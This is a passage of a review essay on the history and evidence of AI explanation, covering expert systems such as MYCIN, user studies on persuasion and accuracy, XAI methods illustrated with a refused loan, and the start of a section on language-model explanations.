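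A user can also misunderstand without noticing. A doctor who misread the Digitalis Advisor's question about "stable" kidney function would have typed the wrong answer. PEA could not have detected such a false belief, because it modeled the user's knowledge as a subset of its own and so could represent a missing concept but not a mistaken one.

### A small range of questions

Moore later described the earlier system's abilities as a "limited range" in *Indexing and Exploiting a Discourse History to Generate Context-Sensitive Explanations*. The system could handle "Why?", "Huh?" and a repeated question. For the first two, it looked only at the explanation it had just given. Its strategies came from human conversations, but researchers had to write each one by hand, and the weights for choosing between them did not change during a dialogue. Moore and Paris supported their argument with worked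 dialogues rather than a user trial. They wrote that empirical studies were still needed to find out what a program should conclude from a user's follow-up questions.

Moore went on to make earlier explanations influence every later answer. In a program for migraine patients, a user asks about the drug Inderal and learns that it is for prophylactic treatment, which means taking it every day to prevent attacks. The user then asks about Elavil in the same way. The program replies that, like Inderal, Elavil is for prophylactic treatment, without defining the term again, and adds that Elavil is the better choice for patients with depression.

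Moore used the same approach in SHERLOCK, which trained technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics. To explain why a step was poor, SHERLOCK looked for similar steps it had already explained. Moore compared its choices with those of a human tutor in eight transcripts, which contained 154 student actions and 30 requests to justify an assessment. In eight answers, the tutor had pointed out a similarity to an earlier action, and the program picked the same actions in all eight. It also suggested three comparisons that the tutor had not made, and the tutor judged these correct and useful for teaching. The test was small, and it measured agreement with a tutor, not whether students understood the explanations better.

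## Did the explanations help the people who got them?

Few researchers who designed these explanations measured their effect on users. Most experiments came later, from researchers who study how businesses use computers, so the participants more often analysed company finances than treated patients.

An explanation may help people by making them more willing to accept advice, teaching them something they can use later, making their decisions more accurate, or helping them notice when the advice is wrong. The first and last can conflict. A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to follow advice whatever its quality, while an informative one makes them follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as a goal only when it results from understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make. A study that measures only acceptance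 cannot show whether it came from that understanding.

### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer consultants. Of these, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and local physicians, 41% of whom replied. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things such a system should do, and the physicians rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Seven of the 15 show the pattern:

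| The system should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

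The physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 items. They did not insist that a program always be right. Surgeons, academics and private practitioners gave similar ratings.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. Their survey can't show that, because it asked physicians what they wanted and didn't give them a program to accept or reject. It also didn't ask what kind of explanation they had in mind, so a doctor who imagined a medical reason and one who imagined a list of rules would have given the same answer.

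Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across the 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the demands didn't change. The lecturers were building consultation systems, so their enthusiasm may explain some of the increase. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but didn't discuss what a designer should do when the two conflict.

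### Which explanations persuaded people?

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that offered trace explanations, justifications and strategic explanations. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

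In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review, Gregor and Benbasat similarly predict that explanations with adequate justification will produce more trust, agreement and satisfaction. They base this on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs data, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. A MYCIN trace supplies the data and the rule, which serves as the warrant. MYCIN didn't have the backing, which Clancey called support.

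Some of the effect may have little to do with the quality of the reasons. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* reports that users who got justifications rated the system differently on almost everything, including ease of use. Giving reasons doesn't make a program easier to operate, so these users were probably reporting a better general impression of the system.

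There is little medical evidence. Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008), cites a 1997 evaluation of CAPSULE, a program that advised British general practitioners on prescribing. The evaluation suggested that advice is more convincing when it comes with an explanation. Darlington gives no figures, and the finding is again about persuasion.

Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, compared groups of experts with groups of novices. The experts were more critical, less likely to be persuaded by the system, and agreed with each other less. The novices had more to gain from good advice but were also less protected against bad advice.

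Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Persuasion is riskiest in those same fields, because a user who accepts a wrong conclusion may not find out for a long time.

### When did people ask?

In many expert systems, users saw an explanation only if they asked for one. Dhaliwal's 1993 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, pointed out that designers since MYCIN had assumed that explanations were needed. There was no evidence that people used or benefited from them. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, a theoretical paper from 1996, repeated that nobody had given a theoretical basis for using explanations.

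In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts made judgements using a financial analysis system. They used the explanations available after the system gave its advice significantly more than those available before it. They also chose Why and How explanations significantly more often than strategic ones. Experts and novices used a similar proportion of the explanations but preferred different types.

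Participants also asked for more explanations when they agreed moderately with the system than when they agreed very strongly or hardly at all. So people who reject good advice outright, or fully believe a wrong answer, will probably not look at the reasoning that might change their minds.

Gregor and Benbasat say people want explanations when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to take part in solving the problem. Even then, they may not ask if it takes too much effort. The dissertation on variations in explanation found a difference between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to request, and suggested that a single keystroke could be enough to discourage people from asking.

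Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), also a doctoral thesis, tested this by changing only how people reached the explanations. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. Two versions of the system contained the same information, but one presented it as ordinary text and the other as hypertext, with links. The hypertext group asked for significantly more "deep" explanations, the kind that supply knowledge of the subject. How explanations made up 42% of these, against 28% with ordinary text. Experts asked for a much higher percentage of How explanations than novices did, and lower percentages of Why and strategic ones.

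The task also affected how much people used explanations. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001), studied 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when they had to work with the program to solve the problem. The increase was larger among those who had explored the explanations in an earlier, guided stage.

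These results compare types of explanation and situations, but they don't include a rate, such as how many times someone asks for an explanation per consultation. They suggest that a designer who wants people to read an explanation should put it where readers are already looking.

### Did decisions become more accurate?

Dhaliwal found that participants who made more use of the explanations available after the advice made more accurate judgements, but didn't rate the system as more useful. Greater use of the explanations available beforehand went with higher ratings of usefulness but didn't affect accuracy. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have kept the explanations that didn't improve people's judgements.

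Dhaliwal singles out Why, among the explanations given after the advice, as improving accuracy. This can't be MYCIN's WHY, which under Darlington's definitions is given before the advice, while the user is still entering data.

In Mao's experiment, the hypertext group's decisions were significantly more accurate, though both groups had the same information available. Gregor found that people who used more explanations solved the problems better. This is weaker evidence than Mao's, because careful people may both use more explanations and solve problems better. The same doubt applies to Dhaliwal's findings on accuracy, since the participants decided how many explanations to use.

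The older studies support different types of explanation for different outcomes:

| Type | Use | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (definitions) | Darlington reports that non-experts used them while entering data | No comparison | No comparison |
| Why, or justification | More than strategic (Dhaliwal) | Largest change in attitudes (Ye and Johnson) | Better judgements when given after the advice (Dhaliwal) |
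| How, or trace | More than strategic (Dhaliwal); experts preferred it (Mao) | Less effect than justification (Ye and Johnson) | No separate gain among the main results |
| Strategic | Less than Why or How (Dhaliwal) | Less effect than justification (Ye and Johnson) | No separate gain among the main results |

The table has no column for learning or for spotting wrong advice because none of the main results compares the explanation types on either. The low demand for strategic explanations doesn't show whether NEOMYCIN's were useful, since NEOMYCIN was for students learning diagnosis and these participants were making a financial judgement.

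### What do explanations add to AI advice?

Recent experiments usually test models that learned from data instead of following hand-written rules. There are now enough of them to combine. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed 33 studies from 27 articles ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). In all of them, people sorted cases into categories, and the measure was the share they got right. Haag expresses each effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

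| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with help does better than about 70% of people without it. An effect of 0.09 means the average person who also got an explanation does better than about 54% of those who got only the advice, so nearly all the benefit came from the advice.

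Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias using a standard checklist of faults in design and reporting. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not reliably different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

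Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation, but these were not the types Ye and Johnson compared. Haag compared explanations that show which inputs affected the result (0.11), similar cases (0.07), and changes that would have produced a different result (−0.02). The first group includes answers to "Why?", "Why not?" and "How?", but these describe what the model did with its inputs. None of the three is designed to give a reason from the subject itself, such as why steroids make certain infections more likely. Explanations that give such a reason did best with the auditors, so the newer evidence has little bearing on them.

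A review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, looked only at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. It found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance but often had no effect or even reduced it.

A harder test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring this joint performance. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found that a typical experiment gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers.

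Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but not the answers, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both, the pair tended to do better (0.30), but the interval was −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate was based on 24 results, against 148 for explanations alone. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the answers how reliable the AI is. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

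The doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey would rarely have had such feedback, because a patient's recovery doesn't show whether another treatment would have worked as well.

### Did people notice wrong advice?

The best way to test whether explanations inform people or only persuade them is to make some of the advice wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

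Accuracy could still improve. If p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice people follow, and o is the share of wrong advice they correctly override, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

If the advice were right 80% of the time, the study's figures imply that accuracy would be 63.9% without explanations and 67.2% with them. If the small fall in overriding is real, explanations would stop helping once the advice was right only about a third of the time, and below that they would do harm. A persuasive explanation can therefore improve decisions without teaching anyone to judge advice, as long as the advice is usually good. This may account for some of the gains that Dhaliwal and Mao found, since their main results don't separate right advice from wrong.

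Other recent experiments found more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people received a prediction alone or with an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came when it was wrong. The explanations barely changed the accuracy of their decisions. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. This last result was exploratory, but a larger experiment points the same way. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 participants identified biological species in images. The model's predictions made them more accurate. Adding explanations gave no significant further gain, but made people copy the model more often, including when it was wrong.

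Explanations can also increase confidence without improving answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants got 37.0% of difficult questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. The explanation significantly raised their confidence. Participants knew that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by accepting every answer. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants.

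This experiment also helps reconcile Haag's results with those of Vaccaro and colleagues. People improve with advice from an AI, but they may still do worse than the AI alone.

People may do better if they look at the evidence instead of the AI's explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to say they relied on the AI more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less. Some participants checked whether the AI's decision contradicted the evidence, and others looked for logical fallacies in its explanation. The correlations don't show which came first, since people who distrust an AI have more reason to check the evidence.

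MYCIN's "You said so", with the number of the question, was closer to evidence in this sense than to an argument, because the doctor could look up the entry and see whether it was right. A justification such as XPLAIN's gives a knowledgeable reader something else to dispute. But no experiment described here compared traces with justifications when the advice was wrong, so it's unclear which would have exposed more errors.

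### Did people learn anything?

Researchers built GUIDON and NEOMYCIN to help people learn, but learning is the outcome with the least evidence. Gregor and Benbasat report in their review that suitably designed explanations improve learning as well as performance. Mao's study, in which participants thought aloud as they worked, showed that explanations could make advice easier to understand, especially when it used unfamiliar concepts. But someone who understands a recommendation may still be unable to solve the next case without help.

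*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* tested something closer to this. After people had identified species with the AI's help, their unaided identifications were not significantly better. The study's explanations concerned images, so the result doesn't show that a verbal reason would have failed too. Haag's analysis doesn't address this question, because it leaves out experiments that gave the explanation only after the task, to help with later ones.

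Explanations may teach people about their own ability instead of the subject. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some participants first received an explanation of how the AI made its predictions in general. This improved their judgement of their own ability, and they handed over more predictions and chose them better. The benefit appeared mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident experts less sure of themselves.

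## How much of this work reached the explanation of machine-learned models?

The recent experiments tested models that had learned from data, while MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and EES explained knowledge that people had written down. Mueller and colleagues call the gap between the two bodies of research, from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, an "Explainability Winter". Little new research on explanation appeared in those years, though some people applied the older methods to other kinds of program.

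### Where the work went in the 1990s

Research on explanation declined along with expert systems, and better explanations would probably not have saved either. Mueller and colleagues list three practical obstacles that MYCIN faced between 1975 and 1980. Without patient databases, somebody had to type in every fact. Clinics and wards had no computer terminals. A consultation took 20 minutes, which was too long. The same review cites several researchers, including Clancey, who blamed low adoption on users not understanding the reasoning. MYCIN's history doesn't settle the question, because doctors without terminals never had the chance to type WHY and see its reasoning.

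The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for EES through NASA's Ames Research Center. Other groups took up the project's tools for producing text more widely than its tools for recording reasons. In the final report, Paris says the text planner went to a language-generation project in Saarbrücken, a German project on multimedia presentations, and Moore's tutoring programs in Pittsburgh. Researchers working on database queries adopted the idea of reformulating a goal. Paris names only the project's two partners and one doctoral student as outside users of the whole framework.

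Tutoring programs kept more of the old aims. Mueller and colleagues describe a 1995 test of SHERLOCK, an aircraft electronics trainer. Apprentices with three years' experience who had trained on it did better than technicians with ten or more, and about 25 hours on SHERLOCK was equivalent to some four years of training on the job. Sherrie Gott, who ran the test, credited the realistic practice problems, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the program's explanations.

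NUCES, a heart-scan project, dropped the usual explanation program. Its builders had recorded a cardiologist's knowledge as concept maps, which are diagrams that link ideas with short phrases, and they realised that users could browse these maps, along with attached videos and sample cases, instead of asking for the rules. Other researchers worked on explaining Bayesian networks, or programs that reason from similar past cases. According to Mueller and colleagues, these researchers often reached the same conclusions as the builders of second-generation expert systems.

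### DARPA pays for explanation again

Machine learning revived interest in explanation because users, and often developers, could not tell how the new models reached their decisions. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 papers and found only sporadic work in the 1970s and 1980s, some attention in the 1990s and an established field after 2010. Their count shows no earlier decline, but they probably missed much of the older work, because they searched for phrases such as "explainable artificial intelligence", which few people used in the 1980s, and then followed references.

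DARPA opened a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes its plan for eleven teams to build models and explanation interfaces and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to follow up.

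Gunning and Aha write that early expert systems "fell short of user needs for comprehension" because a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Clancey and Swartout had made the same criticism around 1980. Clancey was also a member of the programme's psychology group, and in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* he names the other members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. In 2019 the four of them and Abigail Emrey wrote the programme's literature review, the source of the phrase "Explainability Winter".

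The plan lists six questions a user should be able to get answered. Two are why the system made a particular decision and why it did not choose something else, and MYCIN could answer both in its own way. Another is how to correct a mistake, which Davis's TEIRESIAS let experts do. The other three are when the system works, when it fails and when it deserves trust. These concern its reliability across many cases, which neither a rule trace nor a design record contains information about.

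Some teams returned to older ideas. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which ignore the user, from "rational" ones, which the system selects using a model of the user's beliefs. GUMAC and PEA had also used user models to select explanations. A team at Charles River Analytics wanted to present the causes of a model's output as a narrative.

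The evaluation plan was more demanding than anything the expert-system builders had done. It called for comparing people given full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a standard system that could not explain itself. Even so, Mueller and colleagues predicted that researchers would have to relearn many of the old lessons. Like the first generation, the new researchers had begun by trying to show a system's inner workings, which was much harder with learned models.

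### Why WHY and HOW had nothing to read

Suppose a bank uses a neural network, a kind of model that learns from examples, to score loan applications out of 100, and approves those that score 50 or more. One applicant earns $2,800 a month, has been in her job for a year, and scores 46. She wants to know why the bank turned her down.

MYCIN's WHY command would look for the rule that the engine was applying and the goal that the rule served, but the network has neither. It contains a large number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusted until the scores fitted the records of past loans. The network multiplies the applicant's income by many weights and mixes it with everything else, so no single weight stands for a policy on income that a translator could put into English.

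A programmer could produce a trace by printing every multiplication and addition that led to 46. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports interviews with experts, one of whom maintains that this full calculation is the only possible explanation of an AI system, and that anything shorter is at best a justification. The printout would be perfectly faithful but of no use to the applicant. Davis had rejected a list of register operations for the same reason. He credited the experts who wrote MYCIN's rules with getting the level of detail about right, but no expert wrote the weights of a machine-learned model.

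XPLAIN and EES depended on a design record, and training a model leaves a poor substitute for one. Developers can keep the data, the training objective and every adjustment to the weights. In a model that scores loan applicants, the objective might be to predict who repaid, which is the same for every applicant, and the adjustments show how the scores came to fit the examples. None of these records connects a low income to a general principle about lending.

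The medical reasons missing from MYCIN were at least known to somebody or recorded in a textbook, but a learned model may have found a pattern that nobody can explain. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) separate two questions that a rejected credit applicant could ask: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. The answers differ if the model relies on an accurate stand-in for the real cause. Swartout made the same distinction between describing a program's actions and justifying them. Common methods for explaining learned models answer only the question about the system.

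### Three methods, one refused loan

**Feature attribution** divides a score among the inputs. One popular version uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose for simplicity that only income and time in the job matter. The software runs the model with each combination of the applicant's own facts, using typical values for the rest:

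| Facts taken from this applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None (a typical applicant) | 70 |
| Income only | 52 |
| Time in job only | 66 |
| Both | 46 |

Adding income first lowers the score by 18 points (from 70 to 52), and adding it second lowers the score by 20 (from 66 to 46), so its share is the average, −19. The same calculation gives −5 for time in the job. Together, the two shares account for the whole 24-point difference between this applicant and a typical one.

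Averaging over both orders avoids the fault in MYCIN's running totals, which made the first rule on the list look the most important.

The number of combinations to average over doubles with every input. Two inputs require four runs and twenty require more than a million, so the software usually works from a sample of the combinations. Martens and colleagues point out that using the software twice on the same applicant can then produce different lists of important features.

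**A surrogate model** is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Gunning and Aha call this approach model induction and cite a 2016 system by Ribeiro and colleagues, which treats the original as a sealed box and learns only from what goes in and what comes out. For one applicant it works like this:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the application.
2. Collect the original model's score for each copy.
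3. Fit a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application.
4. Present the formula as the explanation.

Here the formula might add 2 points for each extra $100 of monthly income and 1 point for each extra year in the job. A surrogate can also cover every applicant at once, perhaps with a rule that refuses anyone who earns under $3,000 a month and has been in the job for less than five years.

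MYCIN's translator could have put that rule into English, but the explanation would describe the copy, not the network. If the copy agrees with the network on 95 applicants out of 100, the other five receive a clear explanation of a decision the network did not make. REX's reconstructions carried the same risk.

**A counterfactual explanation** describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The applicant needs 4 more points, so either an extra $200 a month or four more years in the job would be enough. MYCIN had to search its rules to answer "Why didn't you ...?" A counterfactual gives a similar answer without any rules, because the software only has to rerun the model with altered facts.

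*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* also uses a refused loan. Telling the applicant that the algorithm produced a "no" gives a reason, but it explains about as much as a parent's "Because I said so". A reason counts as an explanation only if, among other things, it lets the listener act in a more informed way. The $200 meets that condition better than the −19 because the applicant can act on it.

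Counterfactuals have their own weaknesses. The one about income reveals the bank's exact threshold, which the bank may want to keep private. Several are usually true at once, so somebody has to choose which to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have succeeded with a higher income, a longer job history and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded if she were a man.

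The three methods cover the old question words unevenly:

| Question | The applicant's version | Best available answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | What counts as income? | None of the three | A definition, which a person has to write |
| Why | Why did I score 46? | Attribution: income −19, time in job −5 | Why a low income should count against her |
| How | How does the bank's model decide? | A surrogate that covers all applicants | The steps that the network took |
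| Why not | Why was I not approved? | Counterfactual: $200 a month short | Why the bank drew the line there |
| What if | What if I asked for a smaller loan? | Run the model again | Whether a smaller loan would be easier for her to repay |

Learned models do best on "What if" questions, which MYCIN's users had no command for, though Tong's JEMAH could answer them. A learned model gives one output for each set of inputs, so answering such a question takes little computation, and users can ask as many as they like.

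*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a history that runs from MYCIN and REX to machine learning, argues that the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees. One alternative is an abductive explanation, the smallest set of facts that is enough to fix the result. For this applicant, it might be that an income of $2,800 and one year in the job lead to refusal whatever else is on the form. These facts resemble the conditions of a MYCIN rule, and the explanation holds for the model itself, which a surrogate's rule may not, but it doesn't show why those facts should matter.

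### What carried over

Of this work, the question words carried over best to the explanation of machine-learned models. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the expert-system definitions, in which Why gives the justification for a conclusion, How gives a trace and What gives the variables involved. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had organised explanations around users' questions in 2009, for devices that respond to their surroundings. In 2020 Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller drew up a bank of questions, including How, Why, Why not and What if, to help designers work out what people would ask about a learned model.

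A designer can use a list of questions to decide what to explain, but still needs a way to produce the answers. If a user picks "Why?" from such a list and gets "−19 for income", the question is Swartout's, but he would have called the answer a description.

Chari and colleagues also took several requirements from Swartout and Moore's list, including that explanations use terms the user knows and define the rest. They added a stronger demand for provenance, a record of where each piece of knowledge came from and how it was obtained. In the loan case, provenance might show that the $3,000 figure came from last year's repayment data rather than a lending rule. RIETO had done a little of this by naming the textbook a rule came from. Chari and colleagues later published an explanation ontology, a formal vocabulary for kinds of explanation and the information each kind needs. It is closer in spirit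 to EES than most work on learned models is, and like EES it needs people to enter the knowledge.

Dialogue returned by a different route, through the study of argument. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) builds on a classification of dialogues from that field and belongs to a line of work that treats explanation as a game with rules about who may say what. It describes an earlier game, by Prakken and Ratsma, that explains the output of a simple classifier by citing past cases. In the loan example, one side would point to an earlier applicant whom the bank refused, and the other would reply that the current applicant differs, say by having no debts. The explanation succeeds if the first side can answer every such reply.

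PEA's dialogues were meant to repair an explanation that the user had not followed, for example when the user typed "Huh?", whereas the game tests whether a reason can withstand objections.

The closest descendant of MYCIN's explanations is the model built to be readable. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) cites two methods, Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS, that learn a short list of rules from data and use the list itself to make predictions. A list for the bank might be:

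1. If the applicant earns at least $3,000 a month, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the job for at least five years, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

In a rule list, the first rule that fits decides the case. WHY and HOW work again, the two conditions that failed completely answer "Why not?", and the explanation necessarily matches the decision. According to *Medical Heuristic Learning*, such lists can compete with many opaque models on accuracy. That counts against Gunning and Aha's chart, which shows models becoming less explainable as they become more accurate. They call the chart notional, so it contains no measurements.

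The readable list still has the gap that Clancey found in MYCIN, since it doesn't explain why five years in a job makes up for a low income. Davis's argument about detail no longer applies either, because the rules were chosen by an algorithm to fit the data, not by an expert to organise a subject. They may happen to match the way a loan officer thinks, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

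### Why more of it did not

The technical break explains the loss of rule traces and design records, but little else. Developers can define terms, keep a record of the user's earlier questions, offer a second way of explaining the same point and test with real users, regardless of how a program reaches its conclusions. They could have done all of this for the bank's network in 2017. The technical break doesn't explain the missing justifications either, because the readable rule list removes the technical obstacle completely and still lacks them.

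The work required is a better explanation for the missing justifications. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, expert-system builders' name for the slow and expensive work of getting knowledge out of people and into a program. Experts often could not put their knowledge into words, and when they could, converting it took long collaboration with a specialist in writing rules. Machine learning spread partly because it needed none of this. To justify the bank's scores, somebody would have to write down why each input bears on repayment. That takes a sentence for income, but it would take months for a model with several hundred inputs, and for some of them nobody would know the reason.

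But the bottleneck was less severe in some settings. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points to PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that added written comments to laboratory reports. It had about 950 rules, roughly twice as many as MYCIN, and the pathologists who used it added them a few at a time without a programmer. PEIRS suggests that maintaining a large set of rules is manageable when experts come across the gaps in the course of their own work. However, commenting on test results is a narrower task than running a consultation.

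The field had also changed hands, and a citation study measures some of the effect. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, collected 20,604 papers connected with explainable AI and grouped them into research areas by who cites whom. They scored the link between two areas as

link = citations between the areas ÷ (papers in one × papers in the other)

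If one area has 100 papers and another has 50, 5,000 citations are possible, so 100 actual citations give a link of 2%. Cunningham and Greene then compared recent areas with the foundations of the field, which they defined as the long-lived areas that did most to connect the others between 2000 and 2010. These were in computer science, statistics and psychology. The study found that little knowledge passed from the foundations to current topics. For instance, research on computer vision cited recently popular areas more than the older ones.

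They also found that work on counterfactual explanations and work on conversational systems cited each other less than their subject matter would predict. The same was true of work on conversational systems and work on contrastive explanations, which give the reason one result occurred and not another. The EES group had treated what to explain and how to hold the conversation as one problem, but by 2023 the two had separate literatures.

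The study does not examine expert systems separately, and its method might miss their influence. It counted an area as a foundation only if the area was central between 2000 and 2010, when there was little research on expert-system explanation. The results are consistent with the idea that a new community did not read the older work, but they don't test it directly.

Knowing the advice may not have changed what researchers did. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and searched their titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation". Only 253 had them, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. Eleven of the 253 cited a well-known 2017 paper in which Tim Miller and colleagues urged researchers to run such studies. Six of the eleven (55%)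 had run one, compared with 54% of all the papers on topic, though eleven papers are too few to prove much.

The headline figure is almost certainly too low. A paper could report a user study in its text without mentioning it in the abstract, and Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. They allow for a tenfold error, which would raise the figure to 7%. An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested explanations with users. Even that is low for a field that aims to help people understand. Most builders of expert systems didn't test their explanations on users either.

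Mueller and colleagues observe that many of the papers on deep learning address other researchers, and that first-generation explanations may also have been more useful to developers than to the users they were meant for. EMYCIN's focus had similarly shifted from users to builders. Martens and colleagues use the phrase "inmates running the asylum" for research that follows researchers' interests rather than the needs of the people affected. One of their examples is a table of Shapley values sent to a rejected applicant with no technical training. In the 2024 interviews, several experts complained that research on explainable AI pays too little attention to the aims and experience of the people who will use it.

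Developers mainly want to know whether a model has picked up something it should not have, and attribution suits that well. If the applicant's postcode contributes −15 to the model's output, the developer can see a problem without any theory of lending. The older work on definitions, dialogue and justification was for people who know the subject but not the program, which is the opposite of a developer's position. This seems the best explanation for why those parts in particular were not carried over to machine-learned models, and it does not assume that anyone had forgotten them.

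### The case for going back to rules

Kang and colleagues argue that medicine should recover part of the older approach. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 70% chance of dementia still has to decide whether to start treatment or order another scan, and a list of influential features doesn't help with that. The doctor also has to defend the decision to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps in court. MYCIN's builders made the same point about responsibility. Kang and colleagues also warn that explanations constructed after the event can sound plausible while misleading the reader.

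Part of their evidence is dated, because models have advanced a long way since the 2024 trial they rely on, in which GPT-4 did not improve doctors' diagnoses. But their argument about responsibility does not depend on how accurate the model is.

One proposal combines a rule engine with a language model. In one example, the rule engine checks two blood markers, a memory test and a brain scan. If all four fit, it concludes that Alzheimer's disease is probable, and the language model then drafts a plan of further tests, treatment and advice on driving. A doctor can read and correct the rule that produced the diagnosis, but the plan doesn't come from such a rule. The older guarantee that an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning therefore covers only the diagnosis.

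Language models could also make rules easier to write. The framework in *Medical Heuristic Learning* uses one to help build, from data, clinical rules that people can run, audit and maintain. If that works widely, it would ease one of the problems that helped to end expert systems. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* treats generative AI as a new phase, in which explanation moves beyond showing how an algorithm works towards communicating with the person who asked. A language model can define a term, rephrase an answer or respond to "Huh?" without anyone having written a text plan. But it can also produce a fluent reason for refusing the loan even if that reason had nothing to do with the 46.

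## Do the reasons that language models write explain their answers?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the question and the pieces before it. It will answer What, Why and How in the kind of conversation that the builders of expert systems worked towards for years. Many of them also wanted explanations to match the system's actual reasoning, and a model's fluency is no evidence that its explanations do.

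### A record of the work, or more text

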